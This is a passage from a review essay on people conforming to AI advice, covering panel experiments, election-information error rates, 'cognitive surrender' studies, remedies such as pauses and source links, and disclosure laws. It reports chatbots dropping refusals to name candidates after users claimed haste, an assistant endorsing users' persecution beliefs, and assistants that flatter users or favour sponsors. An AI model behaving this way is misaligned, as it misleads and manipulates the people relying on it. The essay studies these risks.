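| Income | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Reoffending | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Dating | 0.45 | 0.52 |

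None of these differences is significant, nor are the differences in accuracy, RAIR or RSR. Averaged over the three topics, the humanlike panel raised the switch rate by about 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points. This rules out a large effect, but not one of a few points.

In a separate check with 61 people, the humanlike cues raised ratings of whether the AI seemed to have a personality from 1.4 to 4.1 out of 6, while ratings of its competence stayed almost the same (4.2 and 4.1). These results fit the credibility explanation.

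Two questionnaire results did differ. People with the humanlike panel felt more in control of their income predictions, and for dating they were more inclined to think the AI could save them effort. But the researchers compared ten questions on each of three topics, and one or two of those 30 comparisons would probably reach significance by chance.

### Social pressure or counting votes

Someone who treats three matching answers as better evidence than one is conforming for informational reasons, and may be right to do so. It is harder to show that a panel of AI advisers also exerts social pressure. Tsuchiya and Baba believe their participants both treated the number of matching answers as evidence and yielded to social pressure, and they give four reasons.

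They first note that people relied on the advisers most in the income task, where people were also most likely to see the AI as knowledgeable. But people who were carefully counting votes would also give more weight to advisers they considered knowledgeable. Second, they note that accuracy didn't keep rising with panel size, as it should if people were simply following the majority. That argument depends on the advisers' errors being independent, but these trees had learned from the same 500 cases, so two more of them may have added little information.

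Their third reason is that people who felt more pressure, or who thought the AI more intelligent, followed the panel more. Across both parts of the experiment, only 5 of 24 such correlations were significant, though chance alone would produce about one. Three of the five concerned intelligence, which again fits vote-counting, and two concerned pressure. The article's text reports one of them, the correlation with perceived intelligence in the income task, for the panel of three, but its table shows it only for the panel of five.

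The fourth reason comes from participants' written comments. One felt obliged to go along once the advisers formed a majority, and another found the repetition of similar opinions "pressuring". Others said they had thought of the advice as a majority vote. These comments suggest that some people felt pressure, but it can't have been common or strong, because average ratings of felt pressure were between 1.1 and 1.6 out of 6 and were not significantly higher with three or five advisers than with one.

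There is therefore good evidence for informational conformity but little for normative conformity. Telling some participants that the advisers were copies of one model could help distinguish the two. Participants who treat agreement only as evidence should then ignore the extra votes, while those who feel outnumbered might still give in.

### Groups of agents on social questions

Pressure seems to matter more when there is no correct answer and the advisers talk to each other. Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, had 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. The agents supported the participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other. Everyone heard the same arguments, whether from one agent or divided among several.

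People who faced three opposing agents moved 0.5 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved 0.2 points away from it. Five opposing agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one did. When the agents agreed with participants, opinions became more extreme with five agents than with three, but neither group differed significantly from the group with one agent.

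People also felt more obliged to agree with five agents than with one. On a seven-point scale, the average was 3.8 with five agents and 3.1 with one when the topic was self-driving cars, and 3.7 and 2.9 when it was video games. They did not report more informational influence. Song and colleagues conclude that a group of AI agents exerts normative influence, but that users don't take its agreement as a sign of accuracy, perhaps because they assume that all the agents draw on the same data.

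The second half of that conclusion is too strong. A larger group offered no additional arguments, so there was little reason for informational influence to rise. Tsuchiya and Baba describe their results as a counterexample, since their participants used agreement as a cue to the correct answer. Their experiment had a correct answer, and each adviser made its own prediction.

The agents also behaved like a clique. They praised each other's points, and the host of the discussion remarked on how they all agreed. One participant compared them to "mean girls but with AI". People would probably not feel left out if three assistants gave them the same answer in separate windows.

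Song and colleagues suspect that five opposing agents were so overbearing that people resisted to protect their independence. They didn't measure this, and with about 30 people per group, the lack of a significant shift could be due to chance. The five-agent group was also about seven years younger on average than the other two groups. Younger participants in that group reported more pressure, so age may explain some of the pressure that Song and colleagues attribute to the number of agents.

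### Watching another AI give way

An AI can also influence people by appearing to be a fellow listener. Sasaki and Inaba (2025), in *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, had 480 people in an online experiment chat with an agent that urged them to eat more regular or balanced meals. In three of the four groups, a second agent called Yuu took the role of fellow listener and expressed scepticism at first. In two of these groups Yuu began to agree with the first agent in the third of five exchanges, and in the other it never did. One of the two groups in which Yuu came to agree, and the group in which it never did, had small talk with it beforehand.

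People's intentions improved most when they had chatted with Yuu and then seen it drop its scepticism, by 0.63 points more on a five-point scale than when Yuu stayed sceptical. Participants' own acceptance also rose sharply in the exchange where Yuu changed its position, although they rated this afterwards, while rereading the conversation. Part of the rise was a recovery, because their acceptance had been lower than usual while Yuu was sceptical.

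The comparison with the fourth group, which talked to the persuading agent alone, does not fully support the title. The reported differences imply that small talk and a persuaded Yuu improved intentions by only about 0.27 points more than no Yuu, a difference that was not significant. Without the small talk, a persuaded Yuu improved them slightly less than no Yuu did. A Yuu that remained unpersuaded reduced the improvement by 0.36 points, which was significant. The clearest effect of the second agent was therefore to help people resist persuasion, much as a single partner had helped Asch's students resist the majority.

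## What happens when assistants in everyday use are wrong

Experimenters decide how often their assistants are wrong, and most of them plant more errors than users would normally meet. Estimating the harm outside the laboratory takes the real error rate and three other quantities:

expected harm = questions asked × share answered wrongly × share of wrong answers that users follow × average cost of following one

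The third factor must cover only wrong answers, because users recognise and reject some errors. Harm is measured against what the user would have done without the assistant. For example, someone who already believed the wrong date for an election is not harmed when an assistant gives her the same date.

Researchers have measured assistants' error rates on a few topics, but most measurements of how often people follow wrong answers come from experiments. Companies publish only rough figures on use, and estimates of the resulting harm are mostly guesswork.

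### How often people ask

OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion. This figure doesn't measure how many questions people ask, and many users want something else, such as a draft of an email. Jones and colleagues cite an analysis from 2025, when ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users. In most messages, users asked for information or practical guidance, and 30% of messages related to paid work.

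Figures for particular topics are scarcer. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), written for the American broadcaster NPR, cites a Pew survey which found that about half of American adults used chatbots and about 42% of those users, or roughly a fifth of all adults, searched for information with them. Anthropic told NPR that in one week of September 2026, users asked who or what to vote for in about 0.01% of American conversations with its assistant Claude. The figure excludes questions about when or how to vote, and it can't be converted into a number of voters without the total number of conversations.

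### How often the answers are wrong

The American midterm elections of November 2026 prompted some of the most detailed recent tests. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes a test that the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned from the consultancy Dewey Digital. The researchers put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, word for word, to seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's Gemini.

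In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, try to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so a voter who believed it might have registered too late.

About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Some of these products have far more users than others, so the average over actual users could be quite different from the 13.9% average over answers in the sample. In Spanish, 32% of voting answers were a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. Refusals leave voters without help, although they don't mislead them.

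The companies disputed some of this, according to *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR report. Anthropic pointed out that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its developer interface, where some safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared Claude's answers there with those on the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

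NPR also ran a small test, asking five chatbots whom to vote for in New York. All five refused at first. Most stopped refusing when the reporters added that they were in a hurry, and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini offered lists of candidates to a supposed liberal voter and a supposed conservative one. OpenAI objected that an experiment designed to draw out a particular response doesn't represent how most voters use ChatGPT. That is a fair point about how often such lists appear, but a voter in a hurry could easily have typed the same thing. Anthropic said that Claude's lists only matched candidates to the criteria in the prompts.

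Another test produced a much higher overall figure, mainly because it counted omissions. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by the research organisation ISD, reports that 29% of answers to general questions in English were incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. More than half of these were only incomplete or unclear. Inaccurate and outdated answers made up 12% of all answers, close to the 13.9% in the first test. ISD counted all of these as potentially misleading, whereas fewer than half of the errors in the first test were classed that way.

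ISD's results also varied by model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate, specific and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 61% for Meta's Muse Spark, which twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Such figures quickly become outdated. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported before the midterms that AI systems had become better at basic facts, but that experts still considered them too unreliable to be a voter's main source.

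### How often people follow wrong answers

None of the election tests recorded what voters did with the answers. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people could choose whether to ask an assistant. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,372 people and 9,593 trials in total. The questions were adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose problems have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

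Some participants worked alone, while others had a chatbot they could use or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot right on some questions and wrong on others. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that in the first experiment, people working alone got about 46% of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71% right when it was correct and about 31% when it was wrong.

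Participants opened the chat on more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice over 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time. Orland reports in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* that, across all three experiments, participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time.

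Some of the people who adopted a wrong answer would have been wrong anyway, since more than half of the answers that people gave on their own were wrong. The 80% therefore doesn't measure how often the chatbot turned a right answer into a wrong one. The drop in accuracy from 46% to 31% is a better measure of the harm. Participants gave about a third fewer right answers with the faulty chatbot. That average includes questions on which they never opened the chat. If the chatbot made no difference to those, accuracy fell by more than 15 but less than 30 percentage points on the questions where people did consult it.

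Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny and let it replace their own reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, such as using a calculator for one step of a problem while working out the rest oneself. The figures show that people adopted wrong answers, but don't measure how much thought they gave them. A participant might have considered the bat-and-ball problem carefully and found the chatbot's explanation convincing.

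In the third experiment, participants earned money for correct answers and received feedback on each question, but the faulty chatbot still made them less accurate. The students in Jones and colleagues' study, by contrast, became much warier of a bad assistant once they had feedback. One likely reason is that their assistant had been wrong every time, while Shaw and Nave's was wrong on only some questions. A user who learns that such a chatbot has just made a mistake has a reason to check its next answer, but still doesn't know whether that answer is wrong.

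Using the chatbot also made participants more confident, even after errors. This could add to the harm, because someone who feels sure is unlikely to look the answer up. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) describes a related effect, which occurred even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. Someone who would otherwise have said they didn't know, and perhaps asked somebody else, may instead give a wrong answer.

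Following the AI had more tangible consequences in an earlier experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024). According to Yazan and colleagues, people in that experiment sometimes followed an AI against clear evidence, even when doing so left them and others worse off. So the prospect of a loss apparently doesn't make everyone careful.

Neither study varied the chatbot's manner, so neither shows whether a humanlike assistant would have had more influence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), which discusses surrender as one of the risks of humanlike AI, acknowledges that Shaw and Nave did not test whether humanlike cues cause it. Among their participants, those who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender, as were those who scored lower on need for cognition and fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems).

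### Medical decisions

Wrong answers about health can do serious harm, but the best-known trial of chatbots with the general public found a problem other than users blindly obeying them. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations. Participants had to decide what to do, from treating the problem at home to calling an ambulance, and name conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some had help from one of three language models, while a control group used whatever method they normally would.

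When the researchers gave the full descriptions directly to the models, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Participants often left out important details and did not always accept the models' correct suggestions.

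An error rate measured without users can therefore overstate or understate the errors that occur when people use the model. A model that answers correctly when given all the symptoms may give bad advice because the patient described only half of them, or it may give good advice alongside several other possibilities and leave the patient to choose. The models in this trial date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The trial compared models with each other and with ordinary methods, but it did not compare more and less humanlike versions of one model.

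### Real conversations

Experiments assign people their questions, so researchers have also looked for signs of harm in conversations that users started themselves. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated tool that protects users' privacy to search 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for ones that could distort a user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's own value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values.

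Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though that could still mean up to a million cases in every billion. In some of these conversations, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED". Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle, healthcare and wellness than in those about technical subjects.

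Some patterns look like extreme conformity. Users asked what to write to a romantic partner, appeared to send the text almost unchanged, and came back for the next message, sometimes over more than a hundred exchanges. Others called the assistant "Master" or asked its permission for everyday decisions. A few later regretted messages they had sent, and the researchers quote one comment, "it wasn't me".

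These rates don't fill the gap in the formula, because Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm. A transcript seldom shows what the user did next. A wrong registration deadline would probably not count as severe, although it could keep someone from voting. Users may also follow excellent advice, and the researchers stress that deferring to an assistant isn't harmful in itself. Their analysis was also observational. People who call an assistant "Master" clearly treat it as more than a search engine, but they may have wanted that before they started using it, regardless of its manner.

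### What the errors cost

Suppose a million voters each ask an assistant one question about voting logistics, and 5.9% of the answers, or 59,000, could mislead a voter. If voters follow 80% of those answers, as Shaw and Nave's participants did after opening the chat, about 47,000 people act on a misleading answer or plan to. That means about 4,700 lost votes if one in ten of those people then fails to vote, or 47 if one in a thousand does.

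The last step is invented, and it changes the result a hundredfold. The 80% is also weak evidence about voters, because it comes from logic puzzles that people could otherwise solve only by thinking. Voters see posters, receive letters from election offices and talk to their neighbours, any of which may correct an assistant's mistake before they vote. A more accurate error rate would narrow the estimate only a little, much less than following a sample of voters from when they ask the assistant until they vote.

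Multiplying averages also leaves out how the factors are related. If people check more carefully when more is at stake, they follow the most harmful errors least often, and the product overstates the harm. For medical questions, the product could understate the harm if people turn to an assistant mainly when they can't reach a doctor, because they would then be least able to check the answer when they most need to.

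Relying on an assistant can do harm even when its answer is correct. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students retained less from maths problems when they used generative AI, and interprets this as surrender on a large scale. Measures of over-reliance don't detect any harm when a student copies a correct solution, but that student may be less able to recognise a mistake the next time.

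### Voice assistants

In its 2024 system card for GPT-4o (a document about the model's risks and safety tests), OpenAI warned that a humanlike voice could lead users to attribute human traits to the model and could worsen misplaced trust in false statements. During early tests, some users spoke to the model in ways that suggested an emotional bond. OpenAI said these risks needed further study, and did not measure whether the voice made users adopt more wrong answers. The warning goes somewhat further than the experiments, which give reasonable evidence that people miss more errors when they listen than when they read, but much less evidence that a more human voice makes this worse.

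The voice assistants of the 2010s were often wrong about medicine. *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021) lists tests in which assistants such as Siri and Alexa gave incorrect information between 8% and 86% of the time, on topics from vaccines to first aid. In a test of questions about medicines and emergencies, 29% of the queries could have led to harm and 16% to death if the user had acted on the answer. These figures do not measure how often users act on wrong answers.

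Bickmore and colleagues tried to fill that gap in a study of 32 American adults. Each participant read out four medical questions to four simulated assistants, which a researcher secretly controlled. The assistants gave answers the earlier test had shown to be potentially harmful. Before answering, an assistant repeated the question, either correctly or in a garbled form based on mistakes Siri had made. Participants then said what they would do.

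People were more likely to say they would follow the advice if the assistant had repeated their question correctly. They may have taken this as a sign of competence, although an assistant can understand a question and still give dangerous advice. Current assistants rarely misstate a question, so users almost always get this false reassurance.

The evidence for the effect is thin. The article gives p = .04, but the chi-square it reports (3.1) corresponds to p = .08 unless the test is for a difference in only one direction. Participants also only said what they would do about imaginary problems. Each assistant had its own name and synthetic voice, but the experiment didn't compare more and less humanlike assistants.

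### Answers that serve someone else

The errors so far appear to be unintended. But the company that runs an assistant may profit if users choose its own products or an advertiser's, and outsiders also try to influence the answers. Users have trouble noticing such influence. Even after feedback, the students in Jones and colleagues' study couldn't tell whether their assistant had made honest mistakes or deceived them.

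Political campaigns already write online material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it, a practice known as generative engine optimization. Bot Mutiny also reports that ChatGPT cited websites that pose as local news and promote Democratic candidates for the House of Representatives. Posing as local news makes sense for anyone who wants to be cited, because in the research that Gardner presents, local and regional news made up 17% of all the assistants' citations and campaign websites only 4.6%. When the questions contained attacks on a candidate, local news rose to 31%, and reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%.

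A biased assistant could be hard to detect even for a user who checks its answers. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time on ordinary questions, but one question in twenty concerns a sponsor's product. On those, it always gives the sponsor's preferred answer, which is right half the time. Its overall accuracy is still about 93%, so a user who checked random answers would need to check hundreds to notice the drop from 95%. Its good record on other questions would also give her a reason to trust its product advice, much as four right answers made Jones and colleagues' students more willing to accept a fifth that was wrong.

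A conflict of interest can arise even without a sponsor. Developers train assistants partly on users' ratings, and Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more often than to the average conversation. A company trying to please its users could therefore make its assistant more likely to flatter and direct them, without anyone intending to mislead. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, so they were studying their own employer's product. Their finding is based on the small share of conversations that users chose to rate.

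### When following is the better choice

Shaw and Nave's results also show how much a good assistant helps. Access to a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points, while access to a wrong one lowered it by 15. If the chatbot is right with probability a, and people use it in the same way whatever its overall accuracy, then

average change in accuracy = 25a − 15(1 − a)

This is positive whenever a is above 37.5%. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, participants would have gained 21 points on average, even while following most of its mistakes. The break-even point is so low because people got fewer than half of the puzzles right alone. It would be higher on questions they could answer well themselves, because the assistant would have fewer wrong answers to correct and could mislead them on more questions they would have got right.

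For many everyday questions, people who didn't ask an assistant would realistically turn to another imperfect source. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that most voters wouldn't spend hours researching their options in a county office. Velez said that a year earlier the advice would have been to use an internet search rather than AI, but that AI tools had since become more accurate. Velez also warned that the tools probably favour more vocal candidates.

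NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time. One expert said a teacher would be delighted if as many students got the answers right with a search engine. Failing about a quarter of the time is poor by the standard of a reference book, but not obviously by that of an ordinary web search.

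Users who reject good advice are also worse off. Participants in the medical trial who passed over a correct suggestion would have done better to follow it, but neither a count of wrong answers nor a measure of over-reliance would include them. If a voter's memory of the registration rules is right 70% of the time and the assistant is right 86% of the time, always relying on her memory would make her wrong more than twice as often as following the assistant. For a registration deadline, she would do better still to check the date the election office publishes, which takes a minute. Someone with a strange pain in the middle of the night may not have a quick, reliable source to check.

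## What reduces unwarranted conformity

A user who ignored her assistant altogether would never adopt a wrong answer from it, but she would also lose every right one. A remedy for over-reliance should therefore raise RSR without lowering RAIR much. How large a fall in RAIR is acceptable depends on the assistant. If it is right in a share q of its disagreements with the user, and each question has two options, a remedy changes the share of disagreements that end in the right answer by

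change = q × change in RAIR + (1 − q) × change in RSR

If a warning lowers RAIR by 0.10 and raises RSR by 0.30, users end up with 10 more right answers per 100 disagreements when the assistant is right in half of them, but 6 fewer when it is right in 90% of them.

A remedy should help users reject wrong advice without making them reject correct advice, and many fall short. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, adding a dissenting adviser to a panel raised relative self-reliance (RSR), which measures how often users keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong. But it lowered relative AI reliance (RAIR), which measures how often users drop a wrong answer for correct advice, by about as much. In Jones and colleagues' study, feedback protected students who had a bad assistant but made those with a good assistant more willing to accept its first mistake. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure,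 but...", reduced over-reliance in Kim, Liao and colleagues' medical experiment, but their effect on RAIR and RSR is unknown.

### Making people think first

Doctors and pilots use checklists and compulsory pauses to stop themselves from acting on a first impression. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions and have tested them on users of AI. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly in 75% of the pictures. Some of the 199 people in the analysis saw its suggestion immediately. Others first had to choose an ingredient themselves, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

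When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed its suggestion 64% of the time if they saw it immediately and 48% of the time if they had to pause. Pausing also raised correct choices from 8% to 27%. But people without any AI got 49% of the same questions right, so pausing recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

Overall accuracy was about the same with a pause (57%) as without one (56%). Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that pausing lowered accuracy on the questions the AI got right from about 72% to 67%. That drop is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, pausing would lower overall accuracy with an AI that was right 90% of the time, because accuracy would fall by 5 points on 90% of the questions and rise by 19 points on only 10%.

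The three kinds of pause did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that asking users for their own answer works better than making them wait. Deutsch and Gerard's students conformed much less after writing down their own judgement, but the group was wrong on most trials, so that study doesn't show whether writing down an answer first would also make people resist good advice.

Forced pauses don't always reduce conformity. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forced pause failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric assessments of violence risk, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. A pause gives people time to think, but they may not use it or may not know enough to benefit from it.

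*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested three other remedies with 397 people. Participants answered logic questions from an American law school admission test and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. They gave their own answer first, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw the advice followed by a reminder to verify it. Another saw it with the words the model was least certain about highlighted in red or pink. A third saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work that out. The results below are for the logic questions, on which half of the advice was wrong.

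| Form of the advice | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| With a reminder to verify it | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| Without the final answer | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Highlighting raised RSR significantly, and so did withholding the answer. Both also seem to have lowered RAIR, but not significantly. Taken at face value, these results mean that highlighting is worthwhile only if the model is right in fewer than 56% of disagreements, and withholding the answer only if it is right in fewer than 70%. Even these limits are too high, because each question had five options and the researchers counted it as a success when somebody kept a wrong answer instead of adopting a different wrong one.

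The reminder was the only remedy that raised both measures. People who saw it followed right advice 1.6 times as often as wrong advice, compared with 1.2 times for people who saw plain advice (p = .04). But that was the only significant improvement in this ratio among 12 comparisons, and chance could easily produce one. No remedy significantly improved the ratio for the jars. The researchers also expect users to stop noticing a reminder that appears under every answer.

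### Sources and contradictions

To reject wrong answers while accepting right ones, users need some way to tell them apart. Links to sources can provide one when the sources contradict the assistant. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 American adults difficult yes-or-no style questions and answers from a fictional language model called Theta. They varied whether each answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

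| What Theta provided | Agreement with right answers | Agreement with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both. Sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by 6. The rise alone was not significant, but the difference between the two effects was. Assistants usually explain their answers, so comparing the second and fourth rows is more relevant. There, adding sources lowered agreement with wrong answers by 6 points and raised agreement with right ones by 2.

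This is the best result for any remedy at helping users when the AI is wrong without hurting them when it is right. RAIR and RSR can't be calculated for it because participants did not answer alone first. Sources also left people more confident in their final answers, even when Theta was wrong. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. Some said that just seeing links made an answer more credible, which would make sources harmful for users who don't open them.

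The links in the experiment led to real and mostly accurate pages, even when Theta's answer was wrong. If an assistant copies a mistake from a website and links to that page, checking the link won't reveal the mistake. *AI Watchdog* reports that, across five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. So a link to a long report may not help someone who only wants to know a date.

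Contradictions can also help users notice a wrong answer. Three of the twelve wrong explanations contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants agreed with 70% of the self-contradictory wrong answers and 83% of the consistent ones. This comparison rests on only three questions, and Kim and colleagues had no contradictory explanations for right answers. A tool that flagged contradictions could help, but an inaccurate one would also make users doubt right answers. Most participants missed or ignored the contradictions even though the texts were short.

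### Medical questions to voice assistants

Someone listening to a voice assistant can't easily follow a link, so spoken answers need other safeguards. Bickmore and colleagues tested two in their study of 32 people with medical questions: a spoken disclaimer that the information was no substitute for a doctor's advice, and having the assistant repeat the question.

Participants planned to follow the assistants' harmful advice in 33 of 64 cases when the assistant repeated the question correctly and in 21 of 64 when it garbled the question. Repeating the question therefore protects users only when it reveals that the assistant misunderstood.

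The disclaimer had a clearer effect. Participants planned to contact a doctor or another health professional, who could correct the assistant, in 19 of 64 cases with the disclaimer and 4 of 64 without it. Most people who heard the disclaimer still didn't plan to contact one. All of the advice in the study was harmful, so the study didn't measure how often a disclaimer would send people with good advice to the doctor unnecessarily.

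In interviews, some participants said the disclaimer made the assistant seem more professional, like a product from a real company. Others thought it was there to protect the company legally, or said they would stop paying attention if they heard it every time. Bickmore and colleagues therefore recommend using disclaimers sparingly, when a user seems about to act on medical advice. They also argue that systems built to give medical advice shouldn't let users ask questions in free text or speech.

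### Reminders that the assistant is an AI

If people defer to an assistant because they partly forget it is a machine, a reminder should make them more careful. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested this in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* with 1,500 British adults, who each discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. One group saw no label. Another saw a card before the chat and a banner during it, both saying the content was AI-generated. A third group also read the chatbot's instructions, which told it to argue for the policy and conceal that it was trying to persuade.

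Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label, 13.1 with the label and 6.3 when people knew the instructions. The study was large enough to rule out a label effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. Nearly everyone in the labelled group remembered the label, so they had not overlooked it. But about 98% of the people without a label also knew they had talked to an AI, and 30% of them falsely remembered having seen one.

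Reminding people of what they already know can't do much. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because labels can fail even when they give people new information. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read policy messages that were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human, or unlabeled. About 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the messages were about equally persuasive in all three cases. Knowing that an answer comes from an AI gives people a reason to reject it only if they think AI is less likely to be right. Many users may think the opposite, as Zonca and colleagues' participants did when they followed a supposed robot more than a supposed person.

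Other studies have found that labeling a source as an AI changes how people judge it. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them, especially compared with a human expert. In another study the survey describes, people rated the source as less competent once they knew it was an AI, but were just as willing to use its advice.

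Warnings about an assistant's faults seem to have a similar limit. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner stating that the chatbot was "AI, not human" had no detectable effect. Two stronger banners warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and one of these added that this can damage relationships. The stronger banners made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but did not significantly change how convinced they were of being right or how willing they were to make amends. The results don't rule out a small benefit, up to about 0.2 standard deviations on how right people felt.

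Revealing the chatbot's instructions worked much better in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, but it addresses a different problem. It tells users that somebody wants to influence them, which would be useful if an assistant favoured a sponsor's products, but not if it was simply mistaken and had no hidden purpose to reveal. The policies in the experiment also had no right answer, so persuasion may have fallen partly because people dismissed good arguments once they knew the chatbot's purpose.

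### What the rules require

Lawmakers have nevertheless made disclosure the main rule for humanlike AI. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with an AI. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, companies must tell users this at the start of the first interaction, unless it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The rule covers systems that hold a genuine two-way exchange, including systems that non-EU companies offer in the EU. The Commission's guidelines give voice assistants as an example, according to the law firm William Fry. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

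The duty to tell users that they are talking to an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act in July and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, but it did not delay this duty. The only grace period under Article 50 was for machine-readable marks on AI-generated content from systems already on the market, and it ended on 2 December 2026.

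The European Commission expects disclosure to help people "calibrate their trust", which would reduce conformity to wrong answers. The experiments give little reason to expect this effect when users already know they are talking to an AI. The rule is more useful when they don't know, such as when an AI with a natural voice phones them. Even then, adding a line to the model's instructions may not be enough for companies to comply. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tested instructing models always to disclose that they were AI when asked. With models from Hume, which makes expressive voice AI, the instruction consistently increased disclosure when the question was typed but hardly changed it when the question was spoken.

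California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. It exempts customer service bots and smart speakers that don't form such relationships. Operators must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and they must have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The law addresses deception about identity, emotional dependence and self-harm, but it doesn't require the chatbot's factual answers to be correct or operators to show how often they are wrong.

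China's rules on humanlike interactive AI also focus on relationships. The draft that the country's internet regulator published for comment in December 2025 covers services that imitate a human personality and engage users emotionally. It requires providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, remind them when they show signs of dependence, and prompt them to pause after two hours of continuous use. It also prohibits using misleading information or emotional traps to induce unreasonable decisions. This prohibition comes closer to addressing conformity than Article 50 or SB 243 does, but it targets manipulation and would not cover an unintentional error about a registration deadline.

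### Whether assistants should be less humanlike

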